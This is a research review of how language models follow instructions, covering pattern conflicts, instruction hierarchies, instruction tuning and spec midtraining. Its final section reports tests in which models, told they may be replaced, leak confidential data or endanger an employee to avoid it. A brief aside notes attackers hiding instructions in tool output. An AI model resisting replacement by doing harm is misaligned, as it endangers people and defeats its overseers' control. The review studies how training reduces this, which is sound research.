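*Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) measured the effect with harmless instructions. The user's first message tells the model, for instance, to answer every question in the conversation with "USA". In the next 1 to 50 turns, all written in advance, the assistant answers general-knowledge questions with "EU". The model then writes its own reply to one more question. "USA" counts as following the instruction and "EU" as following the pattern.

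They tested 13 models with 16 instructions. Five required a fixed answer, such as "USA" or "The earth is round". Eight set a task that required a new reply each time, such as translating into Russian when the earlier replies were in French, or writing JavaScript when the earlier replies were in Python. The other three were for a follow-up experiment. Each model had 420 trials per instruction, spread over 12 conversation lengths.

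The table gives results for seven of the models. "Half-way point" is the smallest number of opposing turns at which the model followed the instruction in at most half of the trials.

| Model | Fixed answers: followed | Half-way point | Tasks: followed | Half-way point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | not reached | 70% | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
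| Gemma 3 27B | 8% | 2 | 38% | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 1 | 19% | 2 |
| Hermes 4 70B | 2% | 1 | 4% | 1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 1 | 32% | 6 |

The average across all 13 models was 27% for fixed answers (range 1% to 99%) and 43% for tasks (range 4% to 70%). These averages depend on the conversation lengths that Camassa and Shiller chose, over half of which were 11 opposing turns or fewer. The half-way points are easier to interpret. Four models gave up fixed answers at least half the time after a single opposing turn.

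Scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and IFBench, a test of instruction following, did not correlate significantly with how often a model kept to fixed answers. For tasks, the correlation with IFBench scores was 0.55, just short of significance. With only 13 models, a moderate relationship would be hard to detect.

Following the pattern is sometimes reasonable. After 43 French translations without a complaint, a person might suspect that the user wanted French. The Bayesian account also predicts that enough contrary evidence will outweigh an instruction that could be mistaken. But the contrary evidence here is the assistant's own replies, which don't show what the user wants. The user never approves of them or withdraws the instruction. It is especially hard to see why one reply of "EU" should cancel an explicit request for "USA" in every answer.

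The instruction also gets further from the final question as the conversation grows, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of distance from the effect of the pattern. Distance can't explain much of a failure after one turn, but it might explain some of the later decline.

### What made models more robust

Most models kept to an instruction longer when the replies varied from turn to turn. Tasks differ from fixed answers both in producing varied replies and in requiring the model to read each question, so Camassa and Shiller designed the follow-up experiment to separate these two explanations. One instruction required the model to classify each question as "science" or "humanities", after earlier replies that were all "economics". This requires reading but produces one-word replies. Two other instructions asked for a few sentences on a set topic regardless of the question, which produces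 varied replies without requiring the model to read the question.

| Instruction | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "USA" | 8% | 10% | 99% |
| Classify the question | 20% | 17% | 93% |
| Write about a set topic, two versions | 40% and 42% | 79% and 94% | 51% and 73% |

Camassa and Shiller conclude that varied replies are the main source of robustness. They suggest, but didn't test, that some attention heads can easily copy a repeated word, while free text depends more on function vectors and may be harder to disrupt. Only the results for Gemma and GPT-5.2 support their conclusion. Llama did worse with varied replies than with one-word replies.

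The company's labels are risky because they are short and repetitive. If the company classifies a week's messages in one long conversation, a run of "do not escalate" labels could lead the model to give the same label to a message about a smoking heater. Using a new prompt for each message avoids this.

Models also kept following instructions for longer when the instructions suited their training. Claude Opus 4.6 followed instructions to repeat "I love being helpful" or "The earth is round" 87% of the time on average, but only 6% of the time when the instruction and the pattern were swapped. Across models, the average gap was 12 percentage points for fixed answers and 4 for a similar pair of tasks. Swapping changes both the instruction and the pattern, so Opus may have scored 6% because it was less likely to follow an instruction to say something false or unpleasant, or because it was more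 likely to continue a pattern of true and pleasant answers.

Reasoning before answering helped both models that Camassa and Shiller tested with it, raising GPT-5.2's score on tasks from 57% to 92% and Hermes 4's from 4% to 60%. Some failures remained. In one case, Hermes inferred the wrong task from the prompt. It noticed that the earlier replies were in French, decided that the user had probably asked for Russian by mistake, and answered in French. In another, it inferred the right task, reasoning that the earlier "EU" answers were wrong and that it should answer "USA", but still answered "EU".

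Training also affected performance. OLMo 3.1's developers released versions of the model from several stages of training. Its average score on the tasks rose from 4% after training on demonstrations to 22% after further training on people's preferences between responses. A final stage of reinforcement learning did not raise the score further.

The user can also warn the model that the earlier replies are not its own. In a smaller test with six models, a one-sentence warning increased instruction following in five of them, by up to 40 percentage points. In the sixth, Llama 3.3, instruction following fell from 100% to 52%. Camassa and Shiller attribute that fall to noise from a small sample, but 48 points seems large for noise, given that the test had 15 trials at each of several conversation lengths.

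Asking a model what it will do is not a reliable check. Models predicted that they would follow fixed-answer instructions 14% of the time, but followed them in 27% of trials after making the prediction. Llama 3.3 also predicted 14%, but followed them 93% of the time. Asking the question also changed some models' behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the instruction 41% of the time without the question and 14% with it, while GPT-5.2 rose from 10% to 33%.

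### How one sentence can change an instruction

Ordinary text can interfere with an instruction even when it isn't laid out as an example. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word as if it were another. They then inserted a sentence that used one of the two words and measured which word the model would use to complete a final sentence. They tested 870 ordered pairs formed from 30 words.

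The redefinition worked well by itself. Normally, the model completes "The cat chased the tiny gray" with "mouse" 18% of the time and almost never with "letter". After instructions such as "letter" means "mouse", the model chose the ordinary word 2% of the time and the redefined word 59% of the time, on average across such cases. The inserted sentence had little effect by itself. When combined, the redefinition and the inserted sentence interacted in four ways.

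| Instruction | Inserted sentence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Letter" means "mouse" | The letter eats crumbs | Hardly any change |
| "Letter" means "mouse" | The mouse eats crumbs | Preference returns from "letter" to "mouse" |
| "Mouse" means "letter" | The letter eats crumbs | Preference switches from "mouse" to "letter" |
| "Mouse" means "letter" | The mouse eats crumbs | "Mouse" becomes less likely, without a switch to "letter" |

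Goworek and Dubossarsky interpret this as the model reconciling the instruction with how the later sentence uses the words. "The letter eats crumbs" makes sense if "letter" means "mouse", so it supports the instruction in the first row. In the third row, it suggests the reverse of the instruction.

Goworek and Dubossarsky's interpretation seems at least partly right, though only for one fairly small model and a deliberately strange kind of instruction. A simpler explanation, that the model favours whichever word it has just seen, fits the first three rows but not the last, where the inserted sentence contains "mouse" and yet makes "mouse" less likely. It also doesn't explain why the inserted sentence has so little effect when there is no redefinition.

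A more ordinary version could occur if the company's prompt defined "hazard" as something that could injure a customer, and a later paragraph about tone described slow replies as "a hazard to our reputation". The experiment doesn't show that this would make the model apply the definition more loosely, but it gives the company a reason to use the word consistently.

### When two instructions conflict

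A prompt can also contain conflicting instructions. This is a common problem for agents, which may receive instructions from the company that runs them, the user, a project's files, tool output and notes saved from earlier sessions. Chat formats mark each message with a *role*, such as system, user or tool. The *system message* usually comes first and contains the rules of the company that deployed the model. Developers generally intend system messages to outrank user messages, and user messages to outrank tool output.

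Models often break this ranking, but it has been hard to say why. A system message has a special role, comes first and usually reads like a policy, and any of these three features could explain why a model ignores it. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) kept the text of each instruction the same and varied its position, role and *label*, a line of text that names the instruction's source, such as "Operator policy for this deployment".

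The study used 1,080 scenarios, written with the help of Claude Opus 5, each with a task and up to five incompatible instructions. In one scenario, instructions from five sources each required a different naming style for data fields, and Qwen3-8B followed the one in a tool's output. The study tested fourteen open models with 0.6 to 122 billion parameters, twelve of them both with and without thinking, which made 26 set-ups and about 1.9 million replies. The percentages below are based only on replies that followed one of the instructions.

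The order of two conflicting lines had a large effect, but which position was favored depended on whether the lines were in the same message. When they were, models followed the first line 72 to 95% of the time. This fell to 23 to 63% when the lines were in separate messages, and models followed the second line more often than the first in 16 of the 26 set-ups. Advice to put the most important instruction first or last is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the instructions are in the same message.

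The value of coming first in the system message depended on the family of models.

| Family | How often a policy at the start of the system message beat a later instruction |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 6 to 17% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 12 to 42% |
| gpt-oss | 63% and 76% |

OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to rank system messages above user messages, which probably explains much of their lead. But they also use a different chat format, and they sometimes took no action. When Laddha and colleagues included the replies with no action, the policy's share fell to 51% for the larger gpt-oss model and 35% for the smaller one.

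To separate the effect of the role from that of the label, they sent the same labelled policy first in a user message instead of the system message. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, models followed the policy more often when it was in the user message, by 6 to 49 points, in all 26 set-ups. The system role may not be the cause, because the chat formats also put the tool descriptions in the system message, which placed a lot of other text next to the policy. In tasks about output format, which had no such tools, no set-up showed a drop when the policy was in the system message.

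Moving the policy to the end made the Qwen 3 models follow it 20 to 48 percentage points more often in conflicts, and gpt-oss 12 to 20 points more often. In 7 of the 10 Qwen 3 set-ups, the model still didn't follow the policy in most conflicts. An attacker who hides an instruction in a web page or a tool's output also benefits when that instruction comes late.

Another remedy is to state the ranking. When Laddha and colleagues numbered the instructions and told the model that the lowest number takes priority, Qwen3.5-122B complied 76% of the time without thinking and 95% with it. These figures still exclude replies that followed neither instruction. When those replies were counted, no set-up reliably reached 95%, even with only two ranks.

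Models rarely mention that they have dropped an instruction. A keyword search found a warning or some hedging in at most 2.9% of replies to two-way conflicts. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), however, a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B's internal activity distinguished replies that would follow the system message from those that would follow the user, with a balanced accuracy of 0.97. A company that runs its own model might be able to use such a probe to flag dropped instructions.

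Other companies can ask the model to point out conflicts. *ConInstruct* (2025) tested a prompt that told models to acknowledge a conflict and ask for clarification. The models did so, but they also asked when there was no conflict. With this prompt, staff at the household-goods company would have to answer questions about messages that the model could have sorted on its own.

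## What instruction tuning teaches

Instructions hardly affected the original GPT-3. Instruction tuning accounts for much of the difference between that model and current ones, but what a model learns from the tuning is less clear. The model may learn to work out the task from an instruction, or it may mostly learn what sort of text belongs in an answer.

### The procedure

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) tuned a 137-billion-parameter Google base model and called the result FLAN. They worked in four steps.

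1. They collected 62 existing datasets and sorted them into 12 clusters by type of task, such as translation or sentiment.
2. They wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset. One for film reviews might ask whether a review is positive or negative. Up to three of the ten turned the task around, for instance by asking the model to write a review.
3. They trained the model to produce the desired response to each instruction.
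4. They tested it on a cluster that they had left out of training.

Training in the third step minimises this quantity:

loss = average of −log p(response | instruction)

Here "instruction" includes the text the model has to work on. For the household-goods company, the instruction would be the request to sort a message plus the message itself, and the response would be "escalate". The loss is about 0.1 if the model gives that response a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the probability is 0.01.

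The fourth step separates instruction tuning from ordinary fine-tuning. A model trained on thousands of translations may translate well without having learned anything about instructions. Wei and colleagues therefore trained a separate model for each cluster they tested, leaving that cluster out of the training data. They also left out closely related clusters, so the model tested on inference between sentences had not trained on recognising paraphrases either.

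With the best wording of each instruction, FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets and few-shot GPT-3 on 10. Scores on held-out tasks generally rose as the researchers added task clusters to the training data. Tuning helped much less on tasks that amount to finishing a sentence, where an instruction adds little to what a base model already does. Tuning made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at held-out tasks, perhaps because learning the training tasks used up their capacity.

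Wei and colleagues also checked whether the instructions mattered or whether training on many tasks was enough. They trained one version on inputs and outputs alone, and another with only the task and dataset names before each input. Both did much worse than FLAN on held-out tasks. The first result is hard to interpret because that version was given no instructions until the test. The second is better evidence because that version still did worse when the test prompts gave task and dataset names, as in training.

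Even after instruction tuning, FLAN scored higher on every held-out task cluster when the prompt included examples. The gains were largest on tasks whose answers can take many forms, such as translation. The examples also made its scores depend less on the wording of the instruction.

### Other early work

The T0 models, which Webson and Pavlick tested with misleading instructions, come from *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021). Their developers also turned existing datasets into instructions and tested the models on new tasks. T0 often did better than much larger untuned models, some 16 times its size according to the survey *Evolution of Natural Language Processing Technology* (2023). T0 had 11 billion parameters, so instruction tuning didn't require a model as large as FLAN.

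*Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) presents a collection of more than 1,600 tasks, each with a written definition, correct and incorrect examples, and explanations. Researchers can remove or alter the definition while keeping the examples, or the reverse, and measure how much worse a model performs. Wang and colleagues trained a model, Tk-Instruct, on this collection and evaluated it using ROUGE-L, which measures how much a response's wording overlaps with a reference answer. Tk-Instruct scored 62.0 on the collection, compared with 32.3 for a T0 model of the same size.

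All of these projects relied on research datasets with clear boundaries between tasks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models, which learned from requests that people had sent to the company's models. OpenAI first trained versions of GPT-3 on demonstrations. People then compared different responses to the same prompt, and OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make the preferred kind of response more likely. Raters found InstructGPT's responses more appropriate than GPT-3's and more reliable in following explicit constraints. These improvements mattered to users with open-ended requests, but the effect of instruction tuning is harder to isolate here because the models learned from both demonstrations and preferences.

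### Empty definitions and wrong examples

Better scores on new tasks don't prove that a model is following the instructions. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, tested this by removing information from the instructions in the Super-NaturalInstructions data. They reduced each task definition to a list of the possible labels for classification tasks, and deleted it for generation tasks. In a separate experiment, they kept the definitions but trained on examples whose answers had the right form but were wrong.

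A model with 770 million parameters did almost as well on new tasks after training with stripped-down task definitions as with full ones. Wrong examples did almost no harm when the model had 50 or fewer training items per task, and only slight harm when it had 200 or more.

To explain the gains, Kung and Peng added a baseline that knew the possible labels for each classification task and picked one at random.

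| Method | Answers that were a permitted label | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 27% | 12.8% |
| Tuned on one item per task | 97% | 43% |
| Random choice among the labels | 100% | 42.6% |

In this setting, tuning had apparently taught the model to give a permitted label but nothing about which label was right. With 200 items per task, the tuned model reached 52%, so further training taught it something besides format.

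T0 got only 34% of these classification answers right, worse than guessing, but more than a third of its answers weren't permitted labels. When the researchers forced it to choose a permitted label, it scored 51%, compared with 47% for Tk-Instruct. T0 was the better classifier of the two, and its first score was low because of how it formatted its answers.

However, the experiments don't show that models ignore instructions. When Kung and Peng stripped the definitions, the prompt still included two correct examples, and when they used wrong examples in training, it still included a correct definition. Either could have made up for the loss of the other. This may also explain why removing instructions hurt FLAN so much more, since its training prompts had no examples.

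Kung and Peng's later tests on two 7-billion-parameter models suggest that this matters. They tuned LLaMA on the benchmark's training tasks. They tested Alpaca, which had already been trained on 52,000 varied instructions and responses, without further training. The prompts included one example.

| Model | Classification, full definition | Classification, stripped | Writing, full definition | Writing, no definition |
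|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, tuned on the benchmark | 59.2 | 56.6 | 48.8 | 45.8 |
| Alpaca | 45.1 | 41.7 | 44.4 | 34.8 |

Alpaca lost almost ten points on writing tasks without the definition, so the definition gave it information that the example didn't. The stronger suspicion, that tuned models learn only the form of the answer, fits small models with little training data, but not the models from 2024 that met a single stated requirement nearly every time in Yang and colleagues' tests.

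### Following instructions without training on them

If a base model can already match responses to instructions, tuning may not have to teach it to do so. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, tested this by training two base models on about 1,000 responses, with each instruction replaced by an empty string. For example, the training data might include a recipe for tiramisu without the request for one.

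A judge model then compared the results with those of the same base model after ordinary instruction tuning. Two equally good models would each win 50% of the time. The table also includes models trained on instructions and responses for a single narrow task.

| Training data | Llama-2-7B wins | OLMo-7B wins |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Responses without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
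| School maths problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Fewer than 10% of the responses began by repeating the question, which could reveal the missing instruction. OLMo's result was almost the same after the researchers removed the repetition.

They then checked whether base models prefer the right response to an instruction over a good response to some other instruction:

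p(right response | instruction) > p(other response | instruction)

This held in 80.4% of cases for the Llama base model and 77.4% for its tuned version. For OLMo, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. A base model can therefore distinguish good responses about as well as a tuned one. It doesn't produce them because it assigns even higher probability to other continuations, such as a second question. Raising the probability of response-like text in general is enough to make the model produce the right response.

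The results with narrow tasks are stranger. Poems are bad examples of how to answer most requests, yet the poetry-trained model answered in ordinary prose when asked how US states got their names. Models kept to their training style mainly on requests that resembled their training data, although the maths-trained model tended to end unrelated answers with four hash signs and a number, as its training answers did. The exception was the chess-trained model, which answered almost everything with a chess game.

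Hewitt and colleagues finally tried to get the same effect without any training. They multiplied the base model's probability for each next word by a factor from three hand-written rules:

p(word) ∝ p_base(word) × p_rules(word)

The rules made the response more likely to end as it grew longer, changed the probabilities of 15 fixed words and symbols, and lowered the probabilities of words already used. None of the rules depends on what the instruction means, but the Llama model's win rate rose from 2.4% to 24.4%.

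These win rates are weak evidence of how well the models follow demanding instructions. The comparison model was lightly tuned and of modest size. Hewitt and colleagues print three of the rule-based answers and consider only one really good, though they add that many others were more reasonable. Developers increasingly include instructions and responses in the text that base models learn from, which would make the result less surprising. But OLMo's developers hadn't intentionally included any, and its results were similar.

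If the household-goods company fine-tunes a base model to write product descriptions, the model may also answer medical questions, so Hewitt and colleagues advise testing such a model as if it were a general chatbot. A model trained only on the two escalation labels might behave more like the chess model, which the researchers suspect was stuck because nearly all chess games open in the same few ways. Their experiment did not test data as repetitive as two labels.

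### Selecting a style or adding an ability

Several groups have gone further and argued that tuning adds almost no ability at all. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, called this the *superficial alignment hypothesis*. It holds that a model gets almost all its knowledge and abilities from learning to predict text, and that later training teaches it which of the formats it already knows to use with people. ("Alignment" here means the training that turns a base model into an assistant.)

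"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes LIMA, a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters tuned on 1,000 demonstrations, 750 from online forums and guides and 250 written or selected by hand. People who compared responses to 300 prompts rated LIMA's at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases and those of text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%. On 20 prompts unlike any in the training data, 16 of LIMA's responses met the prompt's requirements.

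This is strong evidence that a small, carefully chosen set of demonstrations can produce a useful assistant, but weaker evidence about the assistant's ability. People still preferred GPT-4's response in 57% of cases, and they may not notice differences in skills such as mathematics when comparing answers to everyday questions.

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) examined how tuning affects individual tokens. At each position in a tuned model's response, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked what it would predict next. The tuned model's token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The other tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and the openings of refusals, and the differences between the two models shrank as the response went on.

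Part of that agreement comes from the method, because the base model always continues text that the tuned model has written, which already has an opening and an approach. Hewitt and colleagues make a related point with chess. A weak program might choose the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, but the right move in the other 5% of cases could still be very hard to find.

Lin and colleagues then tried to replace tuning with a prompt of about 1,000 tokens, which contained a general description of a good assistant and three in-context examples written in the style of such an assistant. On their own test, where other models graded responses from 1 to 5, the base version of Mistral 7B averaged 4.63 with this prompt, compared with 4.44 for the tuned version. They thought coding, mathematics and work as an agent might still need tuning.

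*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with more models on MT-Bench, an established test in which a judge model grades two successive replies from 1 to 10.

| Model | Base with three examples: first reply | Second reply | Tuned version: first reply | Second reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 5.86 | 7.31 | 6.39 |
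| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 6.61 | 7.37 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 5.09 | 8.96 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 5.04 | 8.96 | 9.03 |

On first replies, the prompt worked as well as tuning only for the two older models in the top rows, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. The tuned versions of the newer models did much better than the prompted ones, but their developers had trained them on far more than a few thousand instructions.

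Some of the prompt's success also came from the decoding settings. Lin and colleagues had set the models to choose the most likely token every time, with a penalty for repetition. With those settings, a later Mistral base model scored 6.61 with no examples and 7.00 with three. Tuned models did about equally well under all the settings that Zhao and colleagues tried.

Zhao and colleagues also altered the examples, as Min and colleagues had done for classification. Keeping only the answers hardly changed the score, which is similar to Hewitt and colleagues' result from training. But pairing each answer with the wrong question lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score from 7.81 to 2.13 with six examples. A wrong classification label is still a possible answer to the question, whereas mismatched answers show the model a consistent pattern of replying about something else.

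The most useful comparison used the same data as in-context examples and as training demonstrations. On first replies, the two methods did equally well for Mistral with up to 50 examples. For Llama 3.1 8B, in-context examples did better with 3 to 30 examples, and tuning needed 2,000 or more to catch up. In-context learning levelled off after 10 to 30 examples, while tuning kept improving with more.

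Tuning gave clearly better second replies than in-context examples did, although none of the data included a second turn. In-context examples made second replies worse than the base model's own, probably because the model copied the pattern of a single question and answer. Adding a second turn to the three original examples raised Llama's second-reply score from 5.31 to 6.44. Training on single replies carried over to longer conversations, which is more than one would expect if the training had only taught the model to imitate the layout of its demonstrations.

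### How the dispute stands

Later research supports the style account for some features of a response. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) examined why tuned models have fewer likely continuations to choose from than base models do. Giving a base model a few stylistic tokens, such as "Sure", was enough to narrow its choices in the same way.

*From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) compared seven base models with their tuned versions and looked for a direction in their internal activity that corresponds to explaining things by analogy. All seven base models had one, and tuning mainly adjusted how much it affected the output. The size of the adjustment varied a good deal, as Qwen 2.5 base models already used the direction, while in Gemma 2 it had little effect before tuning. Davidson and colleagues found that a tuned model's instruction vectors can work in its base version, which also suggests that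 tuning builds on what the base model already has. The evidence is limited, though, because analogies are a single feature of style and the vectors covered only simple tasks.

*What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) reviews the dispute and argues that reasoning ability may be less superficial than the earlier results suggested. It cites research in which performance kept rising with more training after the base stage. The demonstrations in LIMA mostly showed how to present an answer, so we can learn little from them about what long training on mathematics or code can add.

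The two sides have also measured different things. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that some supporters count how few demonstrations a model needs, others count how few of its parameters have to change, and others show that a prompt can work without changing any. It proposes instead measuring how complex a task remains given the base model's weights. Under this definition, tuning could be superficial for translation but not for mathematics, which seems more sensible than a single verdict for all tasks.

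The most durable finding is that base models already connect instructions with suitable responses, so a small amount of training can make them answer ordinary requests. The evidence never fully supported the broader claim that almost all of a model's ability comes from pretraining. That claim looks weakest for reasoning models, which developers now train at length after pretraining.

### Training on the instruction itself

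In every case so far, the model learned from responses, with or without instructions. Developers could also train a model on the text of an instruction without demonstrations, hoping it will later follow the instruction. For example, the company might add its escalation policy to the training text instead of writing it in every prompt.

In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) tested this with small, randomly generated programs. Each program applies a series of arithmetic steps to a whole number and returns the output. The "instruction" is the program's code, and a training demonstration shows the output for a particular input. The model has to work out the output for new inputs without the code in its prompt.

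Training on the code alone achieved very little. A model can learn to reproduce a text without learning to do what it describes, just as a new employee can recite a policy and not know what to do with the smoking heater. The researchers therefore added an earlier stage:

1. Train on the code of 100 programs together with 30 demonstrations of each.
2. Train on the code of 100 new programs, with no demonstrations.

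Learning a program's code reduces the loss −log p(code | program's name), and learning to run the program reduces the loss −log p(result | program's name, input). The first stage trains on both losses, so the model can learn how a program's text relates to its results. The second stage trains only on the code loss.

After both stages, Qwen3-14B gave correct results for the new programs 37% of the time. Either stage alone produced low or negligible scores. In the second stage, training on a single program's code worked at least as well as training on up to 100 demonstrations of that program. The models trained on demonstrations had also gone through the first stage, so the comparison is fair in that respect.

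The figure of 100 counts training demonstrations, so it isn't an effective sample size. It also excludes the 3,000 demonstrations used in the first stage, so the method saves work only for somebody who has many procedures to teach. Each instruction appeared five times in training, and the method depended on varying the text that introduced it. The 37% score is low, since a model could do the same task much more reliably with the code in its prompt.

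Models also learned better from code than from descriptions of the same programs in ordinary language, although the gap was smaller for larger models. This is discouraging for companies whose policies exist only in prose. Cook and colleagues also reversed the order, training on all the code first and on demonstrations of some programs afterwards. This also worked, but it worked much better when the later stage used reinforcement learning, because models trained on written demonstrations tended at first to memorise them.

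A further experiment suggests combining code with demonstrations. The researchers invented three ciphers, which disguise a message by shifting its letters along the alphabet, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on them. When most demonstrations used only a few shifts, the model did worse on the others. Training on the cipher's code, after a first stage with ordinary programming problems, gave more consistent results across shifts. Training on both the code and the same unbalanced demonstrations worked best. Cook and colleagues suggest that the code corrected the bias in the demonstrations, while the demonstrations gave the model practice applying the procedure.

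The company's old messages might have a similar bias, for example if nearly all recorded hazards involve chargers. A written rule in the training data could in principle help the model recognise a dangerous kettle. But unlike a cipher's code, the term "safety hazard" doesn't specify the right answer for every input.

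## Training on stated principles and training on demonstrations

Developers of general assistants want them to be honest, to respect the people they work for and to refuse some requests. They can express most of this only in prose, which is less exact than a program or a cipher. Some developers have written these aims into a behaviour specification, and researchers have begun to test whether training a model on its content adds anything to training on examples of good behaviour.

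### Rules and reasons

Two prominent specifications are OpenAI's Model Spec and the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) traces some of the differences between them to two views of how to guide a model. The Model Spec puts more emphasis on clear rules for the model to follow, while the constitution puts more on values and judgement that the model can apply in context. The study came out of Anthropic and its fellowship programme, so this comparison is partly one developer's view of a competitor's document.

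Training a model on the reasons for its rules may help it respond appropriately in situations that no rule covers. But a longer list of rules would cover more situations, and values may be too vague to constrain a model in an unfamiliar one. The household-goods company would face the same choice if its model wrote to customers. The rule "tell the customer to unplug a smoking product" is easy to check but doesn't cover a gas heater. The reason behind the rule, that nobody should get hurt while waiting for a reply, does cover the heater but doesn't specify what the model should tell the customer to do.

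### What good examples leave open

The standard way to make a model follow its specification is to fine-tune it on demonstrations. Demonstrations have the same weakness as the company's three in-context examples, because a set of good responses usually fits more than one principle. If an assistant refuses to help forge a receipt, it may be following a principle about honesty, a principle about obeying the law, or a habit of refusing anything to do with receipts.

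While training Gemini 3 Flash in 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote demonstrations in which the model asked for clarification when a question was unclear. The trained model asked for clarification all the time, even in response to "What is 1+1?" Each demonstration was reasonable, but together they fitted the simpler rule "always ask". The team now searches each dataset for patterns that occur too often before training on it.

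An earlier method, *deliberative alignment*, tries to close the gap by including the specification's reasoning in the demonstrations. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in 2024. A model receives a request with the relevant part of the specification, and writes out how the text applies before it answers. The developer then removes the specification from the prompt and trains on the request, the reasoning and the answer. The trained model should learn to recall and apply the principles when they are not in the prompt. A stage of reinforcement learning follows.

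### Two values from the same cheese

Li and colleagues add a stage called *model spec midtraining* before training on demonstrations. Another model first writes a large and varied collection of documents that discuss the specification and the reasons for it. The model being trained learns to predict these documents, as it did with ordinary text, and then trains on demonstrations. The documents are meant to teach it what the developer wants and why, and the demonstrations are meant to teach it to act accordingly.

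In a toy experiment, Li and colleagues used demonstration conversations in which an assistant stated preferences about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Such a preference could come from a liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or just a taste in cheese. They wrote two specifications that contained the same cheese preferences, one explaining them by affordability and the other by American culture. They trained one copy of the base model Llama 3.1 8B on documents about the first specification and another copy on documents about the second, then trained both copies on the same cheese conversations.

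The two models generalised differently. The model trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper items in areas that were absent from the demonstrations, such as art, transport and fashion. The model trained on the America documents took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained with the documents and ordinary instruction tuning, but without the cheese conversations, showed the values less strongly.

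That last comparison matters, because documents full of praise for affordable things might make a model favour them without any help from the cheese. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment as closely as they could on six models to separate the two effects. They measured the strength of a value, T, with and without the documents and with and without the cheese conversations, and calculated:

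T(both) − T(conversations only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

The result is positive if training on the documents and conversations together has a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a model prefers the affordable option 40% of the time when trained on neither, 45% when trained on the conversations alone and 60% when trained on the documents alone. The separate gains are 5 and 20 points, so the documents change what the model learns from the conversations only if the model trained on both scores above 65%.

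| Model | Affordability | America |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 | +0.160 |
| Gemma | +0.115 | +0.043 |
| OLMo | −0.008 | +0.092 |
| Qwen | −0.025 | +0.020 |
| Mistral Nemo | +0.199 | +0.010 |
| Granite | +0.084 | +0.062 |

Six of the twelve figures are clearly above zero, one is marginal, and five can't be distinguished from zero. Only Granite showed a clear effect for both values. Baines and colleagues call the effect small and inconsistent at this scale. They trained each version only once and had to reconstruct some of the data, so the individual figures are rough. The cheese experiment is still evidence that documents can settle an ambiguity in the demonstrations, but not that they reliably do.

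### Simulated office tasks

Li and colleagues also tested a more serious behaviour in simulated office tasks, where the model handles a company's email, discovers that it may be replaced, and can prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential data or endangering an employee. They wrote a specification about self-preservation, which explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that the end justifies the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The demonstrations were single replies in ordinary conversations, with no email or tools, so the tests were very different from the training data.

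Baines and colleagues later reran the tests on the trained models that Li and colleagues had released. The table shows the share of harmful actions in both studies. "Reasoning" means the demonstrations included written-out reasoning, as in the first stage of deliberative alignment.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, Li | Qwen2.5-32B, Baines | Qwen3-32B, Li | Qwen3-32B, Baines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 68% | 67% | 54% | 51% |
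| Demonstrations with reasoning | 48% | 48% | 14% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations with reasoning | 5% | 3% | 7% | 11% |

The large effect on Qwen2.5 is well supported. On Qwen3, the demonstrations alone produced most of the reduction, and in the second set of measurements the documents lowered the rate by only three more points. Documents followed by demonstrations without reasoning also outperformed demonstrations with reasoning on both models, so developers might get much of the benefit without training directly on a model's reasoning. This could help those who want to check that reasoning for signs of trouble without shaping it.

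The order of training in the office experiments differed from that in the cheese experiment. In the online discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, one of the researchers explained that the office experiments started with instruction-tuned models to test whether the method helps finished products. A commenter worried that a model that already has an idea of what it is might treat the documents as a description of what people want it to display. Nothing in the office results suggests that this happened, but the experiments weren't designed to detect it.

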